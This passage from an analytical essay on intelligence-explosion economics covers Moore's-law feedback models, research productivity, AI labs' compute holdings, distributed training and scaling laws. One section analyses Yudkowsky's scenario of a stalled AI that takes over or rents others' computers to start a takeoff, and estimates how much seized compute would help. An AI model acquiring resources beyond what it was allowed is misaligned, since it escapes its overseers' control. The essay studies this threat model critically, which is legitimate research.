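The benefit of adding more researchers is also uncertain. Yudkowsky believed that science had progressed at a roughly constant pace although the number of scientists had grown enormously, but he admitted that he was judging most fields from outside. If the reason is that problems get harder or that discoveries must come one after another, millions of AI researchers would face the same difficulty, but they might avoid much of it if the reason is bureaucracy and duplicated work. Nobody has directly measured what a human-level mind would discover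 at ten times human speed, either.

Better design can be measured as it is in chess, by how much extra computing power an old program needs to match a new one. This works only if more computing power would let the old program catch up. If no number of chimpanzees could learn linear algebra, for example, then the human advantage can't be measured in extra chimpanzee brain.

Hardware and design also affect each other's returns. Yudkowsky compared this to a $1 million invention that makes a company 1% more efficient, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and an excellent one for a $1 billion company. In the same way, a better algorithm may be worth more on a larger computer. He thought a stalled AI design might therefore begin to improve itself if it were given vastly more hardware, but he saw very little way to estimate how likely this was.

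## Whether faster researchers would speed up Moore's law

Better hardware can help people design the next generation of hardware. In December 2008, Yudkowsky used Moore's law to illustrate his view that this feedback was weak but could become strong if the engineers were software. He chose Moore's law because it was a simple growth curve that his readers already knew.

### Intel with older and newer computers

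A commenter repeatedly told Yudkowsky that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky proposed testing for recursion by suddenly changing how much has accumulated and seeing how much the growth rate changes. Suppose two people each find $10,000. One always invests half of any money she comes across, so her income rises and she has more to invest the next year. The other buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, so the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income. Only the first investor has a strong feedback loop.

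Yudkowsky applied the test to the chipmaker Intel. He asked what would happen if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed without learning how the chips worked. He expected "not all that much" in either case. The time chips take to double in speed might change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the newer ones. He guessed that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, and he invited anyone who worked there to correct him.

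Hanson asked how Yudkowsky distinguished a "tremendous" influence from a "fractional" one. His guess implies that each doubling of the engineers' computing power speeds up their research by less than 1%. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they double between six and seven times in ten years and become about 100 times faster. Cutting the doubling time from 18 months to 17 makes research about 6% faster, and that gain is spread over all of those doublings.

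The guess about the 1998 computers is harder to believe. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the largest Core i7 processor had over two billion transistors, and that engineers by then needed computers to design such chips. If checking a design takes one night, a machine a hundred times slower would take more than three months, while one a hundred times faster would save less than a night. Intel could therefore lose far more from slower computers than it would gain from faster ones.

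### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were brain emulations running on the chips they designed. He put everyone else on the same chips, including customers and investors, and assumed that robots would speed up along with the computers. If the chips became twice as fast, everyone would think and work twice as fast.

With human engineers, we can't tell from the historical record whether chips improve with calendar time or with the time engineers spend on them, because both pass at the same rate. Yudkowsky thought the second was more plausible as a cause. Let *y* be the total working time that the engineers have experienced, in units chosen so that chips become *e* times (about 2.72 times) as fast in one unit. The speed of the chips is then *e*^*y*. For human engineers, *y* is the same as calendar time *t*, and the result is ordinary Moore's law.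 Emulated engineers experience time at the speed of their chips, so

d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*.

To solve this, rewrite it as *e*^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t* and integrate both sides. This gives *e*^(−*y*) = *C* − *t*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point, and therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

The speed of the chips is 1/(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*.

If the speed starts at 1, *C* is one unit of time, which is how long chips take to become *e* times as fast at the initial rate. If chips double in speed every 18 months, that is 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, after which the speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky also described the process in steps, where the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months.

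The totals differ because the engineers get the faster chips at different times. In the stepwise version, they stay on the old chips until they finish a whole doubling. In the equation, they benefit from every small improvement immediately, so the first doubling takes only 13 months and the second 6.5. If they upgraded after every nine months of their own time, the total would be about 31 months.

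Yudkowsky didn't expect anything to become infinite, since known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time. He argued that delays would also be short in calendar time. Suppose human engineers would have been stuck on a problem for ten years from 2020. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months from 2008, emulated engineers would be running 256 times faster by the time they reached the same problem. They would still need ten years of their own time to solve it, but only two weeks would pass on the calendar.

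He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". It leaves out the extra researchers that cheaper computing would allow, which Shulman's model of emulations included, and attempts to make the researchers smarter. He added that if slow sensors and robotic hands were holding up research, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead.

The explosion happens because everything speeds up together. Suppose half of each 18-month doubling is thinking and the other half is waiting for something that faster thinking can't hurry, such as a chemical process or factory construction. Even infinitely fast engineers would then need nine months for each doubling. Chips would improve twice as fast, but there would be no explosion. If the unavoidable wait were only one month, chips would improve up to 18 times as fast.

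Yudkowsky expected people to work on shortening such waits. There is little reason to build much faster laboratory equipment while human brains are slow, but there would be once researchers could think faster. He admitted that new equipment takes time to build, and compared this delay to the late release of a small share of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. If those neutrons had not been delayed, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

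### The conversation with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky had argued about Moore's law years earlier with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts technology by extending exponential trends. One of Kurzweil's charts extended a single historical trend to show when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. When they first met, in 2001, Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers into a world with such powerful minds. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would keep going because of machine superintelligence.

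In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky objected that this treats the trend as the cause and assumes that engineers adjust to keep it on schedule. He thought the engineers' work causes the trend. They have to solve a series of problems to improve chips, and Moore's law records how fast humans have solved them, so faster engineers should speed it up. For the trend to stay the same, chips would have to become harder to improve at exactly the rate that minds got better at improving them, and he saw no reason to expect that. He added that Kurzweil had answered on the spot and might have changed his mind since.

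Yudkowsky thought the millionfold speed-up he had described at Jane Street was physically possible, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. With that speed-up, researchers would get through 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds, and it would be strange if they still took 18 months to design the next generation of chips. Conversely, if every engineer thought a thousand times more slowly, 18 months of work would take 1,500 years, and hardly anyone would expect chips to keep improving on the old schedule.

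A trend produced by human thought might not continue if the speed of thought changes. Yudkowsky took this principle from the economist Robert Lucas, who made a similar point about inflation in 1976. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect more inflation and the old relationship changed. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of a trend if they want to know what will happen when one of those causes changes.

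*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) objects that the engineers behind Moore's law changed over time. Their genes may have stayed the same, but their education, software, machines and networks improved enormously. The correction is fair, because the historical trend already includes the benefit of better tools. But it doesn't explain why the trend would stay the same if the engineers also thought a thousand times faster.

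Lucas's principle shows why the old trend might fail, but it doesn't provide a new trend to replace it. Yudkowsky conceded that his approach depends on quantities nobody can observe directly, such as how difficult it is to improve a chip, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. By contrast, people have measured the 18-month doubling time for chips.

### The growing number of researchers

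Hanson had criticised the recursion equation when Yudkowsky first posted it. He said it was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that things can contribute to each other's growth in a loop without that growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed, and again gave the self-optimising compiler as an example.

The equation has one variable for all research, so it doesn't include the number of researchers, which matters a lot. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014, this number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each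 researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by about 6.8% a year.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether this means that ideas became harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips would have more than 30 million times as many transistors, so the next doubling unsurprisingly takes more people than the first. Researchers have become vastly more productive if you count the transistors each one adds. Both descriptions are correct, but percentage growth is the relevant measure here because Yudkowsky's equation assumes that constant effort produces constant percentage growth.

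Bloom and colleagues suggest a different equation. If *A* is the number of transistors on a chip and *S* is the number of researchers, then

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = α · *A*^(−β) · *S*.

The constant α sets the overall speed, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. When β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep chips doubling at a steady rate. For chips, β was about 0.2, because researchers' productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%. For the whole US economy, β was about 3.4.

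These figures show that Yudkowsky's 2013 report was wrong to argue that human engineers could not have achieved exponential growth if the difficulty of improving chips had risen fast enough to prevent an explosion. They could have, if the number of engineers grew each year. He already knew that Intel had been investing exponentially more in research, although he noted that its chips improved faster than its spending grew.

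We can test whether his conclusion still holds by replacing *e*^*y* with *y*^*p*, so that chip speed grows as a power of total research time instead of exponentially. If the engineers run on the chips they design, the recursion equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*. As with the growth rules compared earlier, *y* becomes infinite at a fixed date only if *p* is greater than 1. For a fixed number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues' equation gives a *p* of roughly 1/β, so β must be below 1 for an explosion.

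The table shows how long the first three doublings take if the number of engineers stays fixed, chip speed rises in line with the number of transistors, and chips initially improve at a rate of one doubling every two years.

| β | *p* | Engineers at human speed | Engineers on their own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Moore's law) | 5 | 26, 30 and 34 months | 18, 11 and 6 months; infinite after 43 months |
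| 1 | 1 | 35, 69 and 138 months | 24 months each |
| 3.4 (US economy) | 0.29 | 8, 86 and 904 years | 5, 27 and 143 years |

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for chips, even though they did get harder to improve. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, companies had to increase their research effort by about 7% a year. If the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, their effort would at first grow as fast as the chips improved, by 35% a year. This is much more than a steady pace requires, so progress would accelerate. If chips got harder to improve as quickly as the rest of the economy does, the extra effort wouldn't be nearly enough to keep the pace steady.

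The estimate of β depends on whose spending you count. The narrowest count for the whole industry gives an 8-fold increase in research effort and a β of about 0.14. Counting only Intel, which was tiny in 1971, gives a 347-fold increase and a β of about 0.4. Both estimates are well below 1.

Faster engineers might help even more than the historical data suggest, since speeding up engineers can be more useful than adding more of them. Yudkowsky noted that Intel, which was spending about 17% of its sales on research, could have hired twice as many researchers to try to release new chips twice as fast, but did not. He took this as a sign that many discoveries had to wait for earlier ones. Shulman suggested that Intel might instead have been waiting to use discoveries made elsewhere.

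There are also reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research spending includes equipment and materials, and faster thinking would not provide more of those. More transistors also don't necessarily make thinking on a chip faster. The speed at which processors carry out successive steps had hardly risen since 2004, so engineers would benefit fully only if their thinking could be divided among many processors. The equation also still leaves out unavoidable delays.

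By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms, and would spread to existing computers rather than wait for a new chip factory, because these gains would come sooner and could be reinvested. An AI that improves by 0.1% an hour and keeps reinvesting the gains improves about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than it would gain from an investment that returns 100-fold after a year.

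### Slow corporations

Improving algorithms doesn't require a new chip factory, but it does require computing power for experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), looked at how much faster researchers would achieve if that supply stayed the same. Greenblatt, who also criticised Byrnes's forecast, wrote most of the essay with help from Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster. They imagined three companies:

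| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that expanded rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

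AutomatedCorp stands for a company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. The table lists fewer chips for the company because its chips have 50 years to run, which keeps total computing the same.

Greenblatt's argument starts with SlowCorp, whose staff have the same total computing power as NormalCorp's but only a week to decide what to do with it. He guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argued that if slower, fewer and less able researchers would make progress at least ten times slower, then faster, more numerous and more able ones should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess was that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times faster.

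The difficulty is that an input can matter a great deal when it is scarce and hardly at all when it is plentiful. In Greenblatt's example, a wheat farmer with a fixed amount of land would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but not much more with a hundred times as much. Likewise, Intel might do much worse with far fewer computers but only a little better with far more. Greenblatt doubted that AI research was in this position, arguing that the compute available for it had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 while both compute and researchers remained useful.

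Greenblatt also imagined aliens who have as much computing power as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and have only average AI researchers. These aliens could wonder whether faster researchers would help them. For them, becoming like NormalCorp would be much like going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. If they would be wrong to expect little benefit, we might be making the same mistake. He concluded that unless we know something specific about our own position, we should expect slowing researchers down and speeding them up to have similar effects.

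But people do know something about their position. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Making the researchers ten times slower would stretch a year's work to five and a half years, but making them ten times faster would still leave more than half a year. The slower researchers would notice that they spent about 90% of their time thinking, and would correctly expect more benefit from speeding up than we should. This calculation assumes the experiments stay the same. Greenblatt expects faster researchers to choose better experiments, which would also reduce the waiting.

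One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that the shortage is of experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than of compute as such. The largest models grew along with compute, so the number of these experiments did not grow ten-million-fold. In that case, the history since 2012 doesn't show how useful extra researchers would be if they had to share the same few experiments. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near their scale. He estimated that this might mean using about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

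The commenter thought this might be a good plan but doubted that small experiments could lead to every important idea. He or she asked whether anyone could have developed models that reason step by step by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2. If such small models are too weak to learn a new method, testing it on them won't show that it works, however quickly researchers think. Another reader added that many methods help small models but do nothing for larger ones, or even make them worse.

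Others thought the comparison was unfair. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and its staff would not know how to use so many because the field developed its methods for a very different ratio. It couldn't complete an ordinary large training run in a week. A field that had always had so few researchers and so much computing power would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models faster. It would still progress more slowly than the real field, but perhaps not ten times more slowly. If so, the argument gives less reason to expect a tenfold gain for AutomatedCorp.

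In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers about a similar question. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. They suggested that AIs could find subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and get more information from each experiment. How much this would help depends on how much of today's experimental compute is wasted, because AIs could recover that part without new chips.

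## What a sudden supply of outside computers would change

Greenblatt's three companies all have the same total supply of computing. Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* considers an AI that suddenly gets far more. The AI runs on a thousand processors and can still improve itself, but the changes it already has in mind would take another fifty years, so it has effectively stalled. Then it takes over or rents a huge number of other people's computers. Yudkowsky called this a "resource bonanza" and thought it could be enough to start a takeoff.

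An AI that suddenly gets more computers is no cleverer at first, because it is still running the same program. How much it gains depends on the program. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Deep Blue, which searched through possible moves, would have needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving at a steady rate. Human chess players seem to improve steadily with hours of study, and he thought this was because they learn patterns instead of searching. He supposed that an AI somewhere between Deep Blue and a human player might need 10,000 times the computing power to improve itself ten times as fast.

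He offered this as an illustration and had no data for it. If the rate of improvement is proportional to hardware raised to some power, that power is 0.25, because 10,000 times the hardware makes improvement 10 times faster (10,000^0.25 = 10). Doubling the hardware then makes improvement only 19% faster. With 10,000 times the hardware, the AI would still finish its fifty years of work in five.

Yudkowsky also expected the extra hardware to make each improvement to the AI's program more valuable. A 1% gain in efficiency would equal ten extra processors on the original cluster, but 100,000 on a fleet of 10 million. He concluded that each improvement would probably lead to more new improvements than before, and compared this to adding uranium to a reactor until the reaction sustains itself.

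### Faster, or self-sustaining?

To test the second effect with a simple model, suppose that doubling the program's efficiency helps as much as doubling the number of machines. With Yudkowsky's exponent, each doubling of efficiency makes the AI's research 19% faster, however many machines it has. The next doubling will come sooner than the last only if it takes less than 19% more work. The table assumes that the first doubling would take fifty years on the original cluster.

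| Extra work for each further doubling | First three doublings | With 10,000 times the hardware | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50, 46 and 43 years | 5.0, 4.6 and 4.3 years | Infinite after about 670 years, or 67 with more hardware |
| 19% | 50 years each | 5 years each | Steady doubling |
| 40% | 50, 59 and 69 years | 5.0, 5.9 and 6.9 years | Each doubling takes about 18% longer than the last |

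The extra hardware makes every period ten times shorter but leaves the pattern unchanged, as it did in Shulman's model of emulations. A 1% gain is equivalent to many more processors when the fleet is larger, but they make up the same share of the fleet.

The comparison with uranium leaves out why a larger reactor behaves differently. Neutrons escape at the reactor's edge, and a larger reactor loses a smaller share of them. More hardware would have the same effect on an AI only if the AI were losing something that more hardware would save.

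That could be knowledge that goes out of date, as with Shulman's emulations. Suppose an improvement takes 10,000 processor-days to find and makes the AI 1% more efficient. On 1,000 processors, it saves ten processor-days each day, so it takes almost three years to save as much processor time as was spent finding it. On 10 million processors, it takes less than two and a half hours. If the improvement will be obsolete in a year, it is worth finding only on the larger fleet. The AI may also need a minimum amount of hardware to test an idea, for example if the idea works only in models too large for its cluster. Yudkowsky's conclusion could hold in either case, but he didn't include such a limit in his argument.

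The exponent on compute matters more than the amount of hardware. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 2026), Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers, 10,000 times the compute would make progress about 63 times faster. If the new machines also ran 10,000 times as many equally useful AI researchers, progress would be 10,000 times faster, and it would keep accelerating as long as each doubling took less than twice as much work as the last. Nobody has measured the exponent for an AI that improves itself.

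Speed alone can still matter. If human researchers would need twenty years to make the same changes, the AI goes from far behind them to well ahead. Speed matters much less if the AI is a minor contributor, as Engelbart's team was. If the AI supplies 2% of a project's progress, making it ten times faster raises the project's overall rate of progress by only 18%.

### Selling, borrowing and state support

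Ten days before Yudkowsky's post, Shulman had described several lawful ways to get more computers. A project with cheap brain emulations could have them write music, books and computer games to sell online, and spend the income on more hardware. It could also ask a few dozen billionaires and company heads for time on their server farms. A government that backed the project could give it a large share of the country's computers. Shulman thought this the most likely outcome, because he expected governments to take over any such project they learned about.

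In Yudkowsky's version of renting, the AI finds a product with practically unlimited demand and uses half the rented machines to pay for all of them. Each machine working for customers must then earn twice its own rent. An AI that could do this would already be an extremely good business. In the comments on Hanson's emulation scenario, Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity" (FOOM is his word for a sudden takeoff). Hanson agreed, and said it was up to Yudkowsky to show why any particular takeoff would be an exception.

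Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has since expanded in much this way, though with people in charge. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one whole data centre and part of another, both belonging to its competitor xAI. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, about a 90-fold increase in the annual rate.

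Private backers have been willing to pay for more compute. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on it, according to the company's filing before it sold shares to the public (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops leading developers from getting more. Selling services and raising money can evidently multiply a project's hardware many times, but so far this has taken years.

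### How much is left to gain

Yudkowsky's stalled AI had a thousand processors in a world with more than a billion personal computers. About 1% of those computers would have given it 10,000 times as much hardware. The leading AI companies today already have a large share of the most useful machines.

Epoch AI compares companies' computing power by converting every AI chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at about 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, at 615,000. These estimates have wide ranges, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch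 AI thinks were operating worldwide. That percentage assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, the five had about half the worldwide total.

The table shows what a laboratory could gain from a tenth or all of everyone else's AI chips. The small laboratory is hypothetical. The last two columns use Yudkowsky's exponent and the compute exponent in Greenblatt's formula.

| Laboratory | Outside chips gained | Total hardware | Speed at 0.25 | Speed at 0.45 |
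|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (1.74 million) | A tenth | 1.8 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI | All | 9.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| xAI (615,000) | A tenth | 3.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| xAI | All | 26 times | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Small laboratory (1,000) | A tenth | 1,600 times | 6.3 times | 28 times |
| Small laboratory | All | 16,000 times | 11 times | 78 times |

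OpenAI could gain somewhat more than this in research, because in 2025 it used only about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If all the outside chips went to research, its research hardware would grow about 17-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total hardware grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. That is almost twice the multiple OpenAI would get by adding every other AI chip in the world to its own. AI progress was fast in those years, but there was no intelligence explosion. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, since people were still doing most of the research. But it does show that a leading company can now increase its hardware more through two years of ordinary buying and renting than by suddenly gaining outside computers.

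Yudkowsky allowed for a scenario, though he thought it unlikely, in which programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. In that scenario, the AI either gains little from extra hardware or already uses so much that a hundred times more would not set off a takeoff.

A small laboratory still has that room, and the world's AI compute keeps growing. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world total. This implies a total of around 44 million in July 2026, although some of those data centres were unfinished. But a small laboratory would have to catch up before it could pull ahead, because even with a tenth of the outside chips in the table it would have about 1.6 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI. It would also need comparable methods.

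The leaders' room to expand may shrink further. In an Epoch AI example, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their hardware each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. At that point, adding everyone else's chips would increase their compute by only 25%.

Most of the outside supply belongs to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A project that wanted a lot of compute quickly would probably have to make a deal with at least one of these companies, some of which are its competitors. The companies also have little compute standing idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A new buyer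 would have to outbid existing customers, which would push up the price.

How much hardware a state could supply would depend heavily on the country. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China held 10% of the total at the end of 2025, it had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. So even if the Chinese government had given one project every AI chip in the country, the project would have had slightly less hardware than OpenAI.

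### Training on scattered machines

These figures leave out home computers. A hundred million gaming PCs, each a twentieth as fast as an H100, would add the equivalent of 5 million H100s. But they would be less useful than 5 million H100s for training one large model, because the machines would have to exchange a lot of data.

In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different examples. After every step, the groups average the changes to their copies. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 144 gigabytes. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that links inside a data centre can exceed 400 gigabits a second, whereas scattered machines get less than 10. Sending the changes would take about three seconds at 400 gigabits a second, but 19 minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

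Researchers have found two main ways around this. Each group can take many steps before sharing its changes, and it can compress the changes before sending them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer methods often let the groups synchronise up to 500 times less intensively. Startups had used such methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, mostly to show it was possible. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit network.

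*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the largest collaborative run of this kind up to March 2026. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections and could join or leave during the run. They compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold, which would cut the 19 minutes in the example to about eight seconds. The model performed about as well as models of similar scale trained in one place.

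That is an achievement, but the run was small by the standards of the leading companies. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done that much arithmetic in about five minutes at full speed. Each participant used eight B200s, data-centre chips that few people have at home.

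A large model also doesn't fit in the memory of one gaming card, so home computers have to split its layers between them and pass along intermediate results at every step. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes a way to compress these results enough for 80-megabit connections. Its largest example, an 8-billion-parameter model split across four regions, learned about as well as one trained over data-centre links.

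Scattered computers are better suited to work that needs little communication, such as running many copies of a small model or testing many small ideas. A sudden supply of home computers would therefore mostly let an AI run more minds at once, which Yudkowsky himself ranked as the least useful thing to do with computing power.

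## What the bitter lesson and scaling laws show

In 2008, Yudkowsky had to make up his figure for what 10,000 times the hardware would do for an AI. Developers have since collected data on a related question by training language models of the same basic design with more and more compute. Researchers have also been learning since the 1950s which programs benefit most from faster computers.

### Sutton's essay

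Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial, error and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), his main conclusion from 70 years of AI research was that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually treat the computing power they have as fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. This helps for a while, but within a few years computers are far more powerful, and a simpler method that can use the extra power works better.

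The machine that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to design detectors for edges and simple shapes by hand, but later switched to neural networks that learn which features to detect.

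Sutton named only search and learning as kinds of method that seem to keep benefiting however much computation there is. He didn't claim that every program improves on a faster computer, or that ideas are unimportant. Modern vision networks still rely on a human idea, convolution, which means looking for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Sutton wanted researchers to work on better ways of learning instead of on the contents of minds. His essay contains no measurements and no forecast of how fast AI will progress, and he chose the examples himself.

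Both sides can use this history. Sutton's distrust of built-in knowledge resembles Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc, and learning from data fits Yudkowsky's definition of an insight. But programs that searched and learned already existed in the 1950s, and their methods needed much faster computers to achieve their later successes. Hanson had made a similar point in 2011.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

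A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as the model, the data or the training compute grows.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly over more than six orders of magnitude of scale. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters.

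Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected the earlier scaling law after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They found that model size and data should grow equally, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla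 scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters in 2021 had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to a training setting. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made models trained on less text look worse than they needed to. They also used mostly small models and left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of their counts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reproduces their recommendation fairly closely by applying both choices to Chinchilla's formula.

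### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues described loss with the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data.

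Their published constants fitted the data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from a graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new ones imply about 20:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

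Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, or 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. The table uses this formula to estimate the gains that more compute would have brought.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times the compute, split equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 10 times, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.929 | 0.112 |
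| 10 times, all on data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.931 | 0.114 |
| 100 times, split equally | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 2.7%, which raises the probability the model typically gives to the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. Most of the loss is *E*, which no model can remove, but the part above *E* falls by a third. Halving that part would take about 50 times the compute. As with chess ratings, the gain can look small or large depending on the unit.

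The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, which a model with a better balance of size and training data could have reached with about half the compute. So one finding about how to divide a compute budget helped as much as doubling the hardware, although it took hundreds of training runs to establish.

The formula is less reliable for models much larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the larger ones grew.

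### The case that compute set the pace

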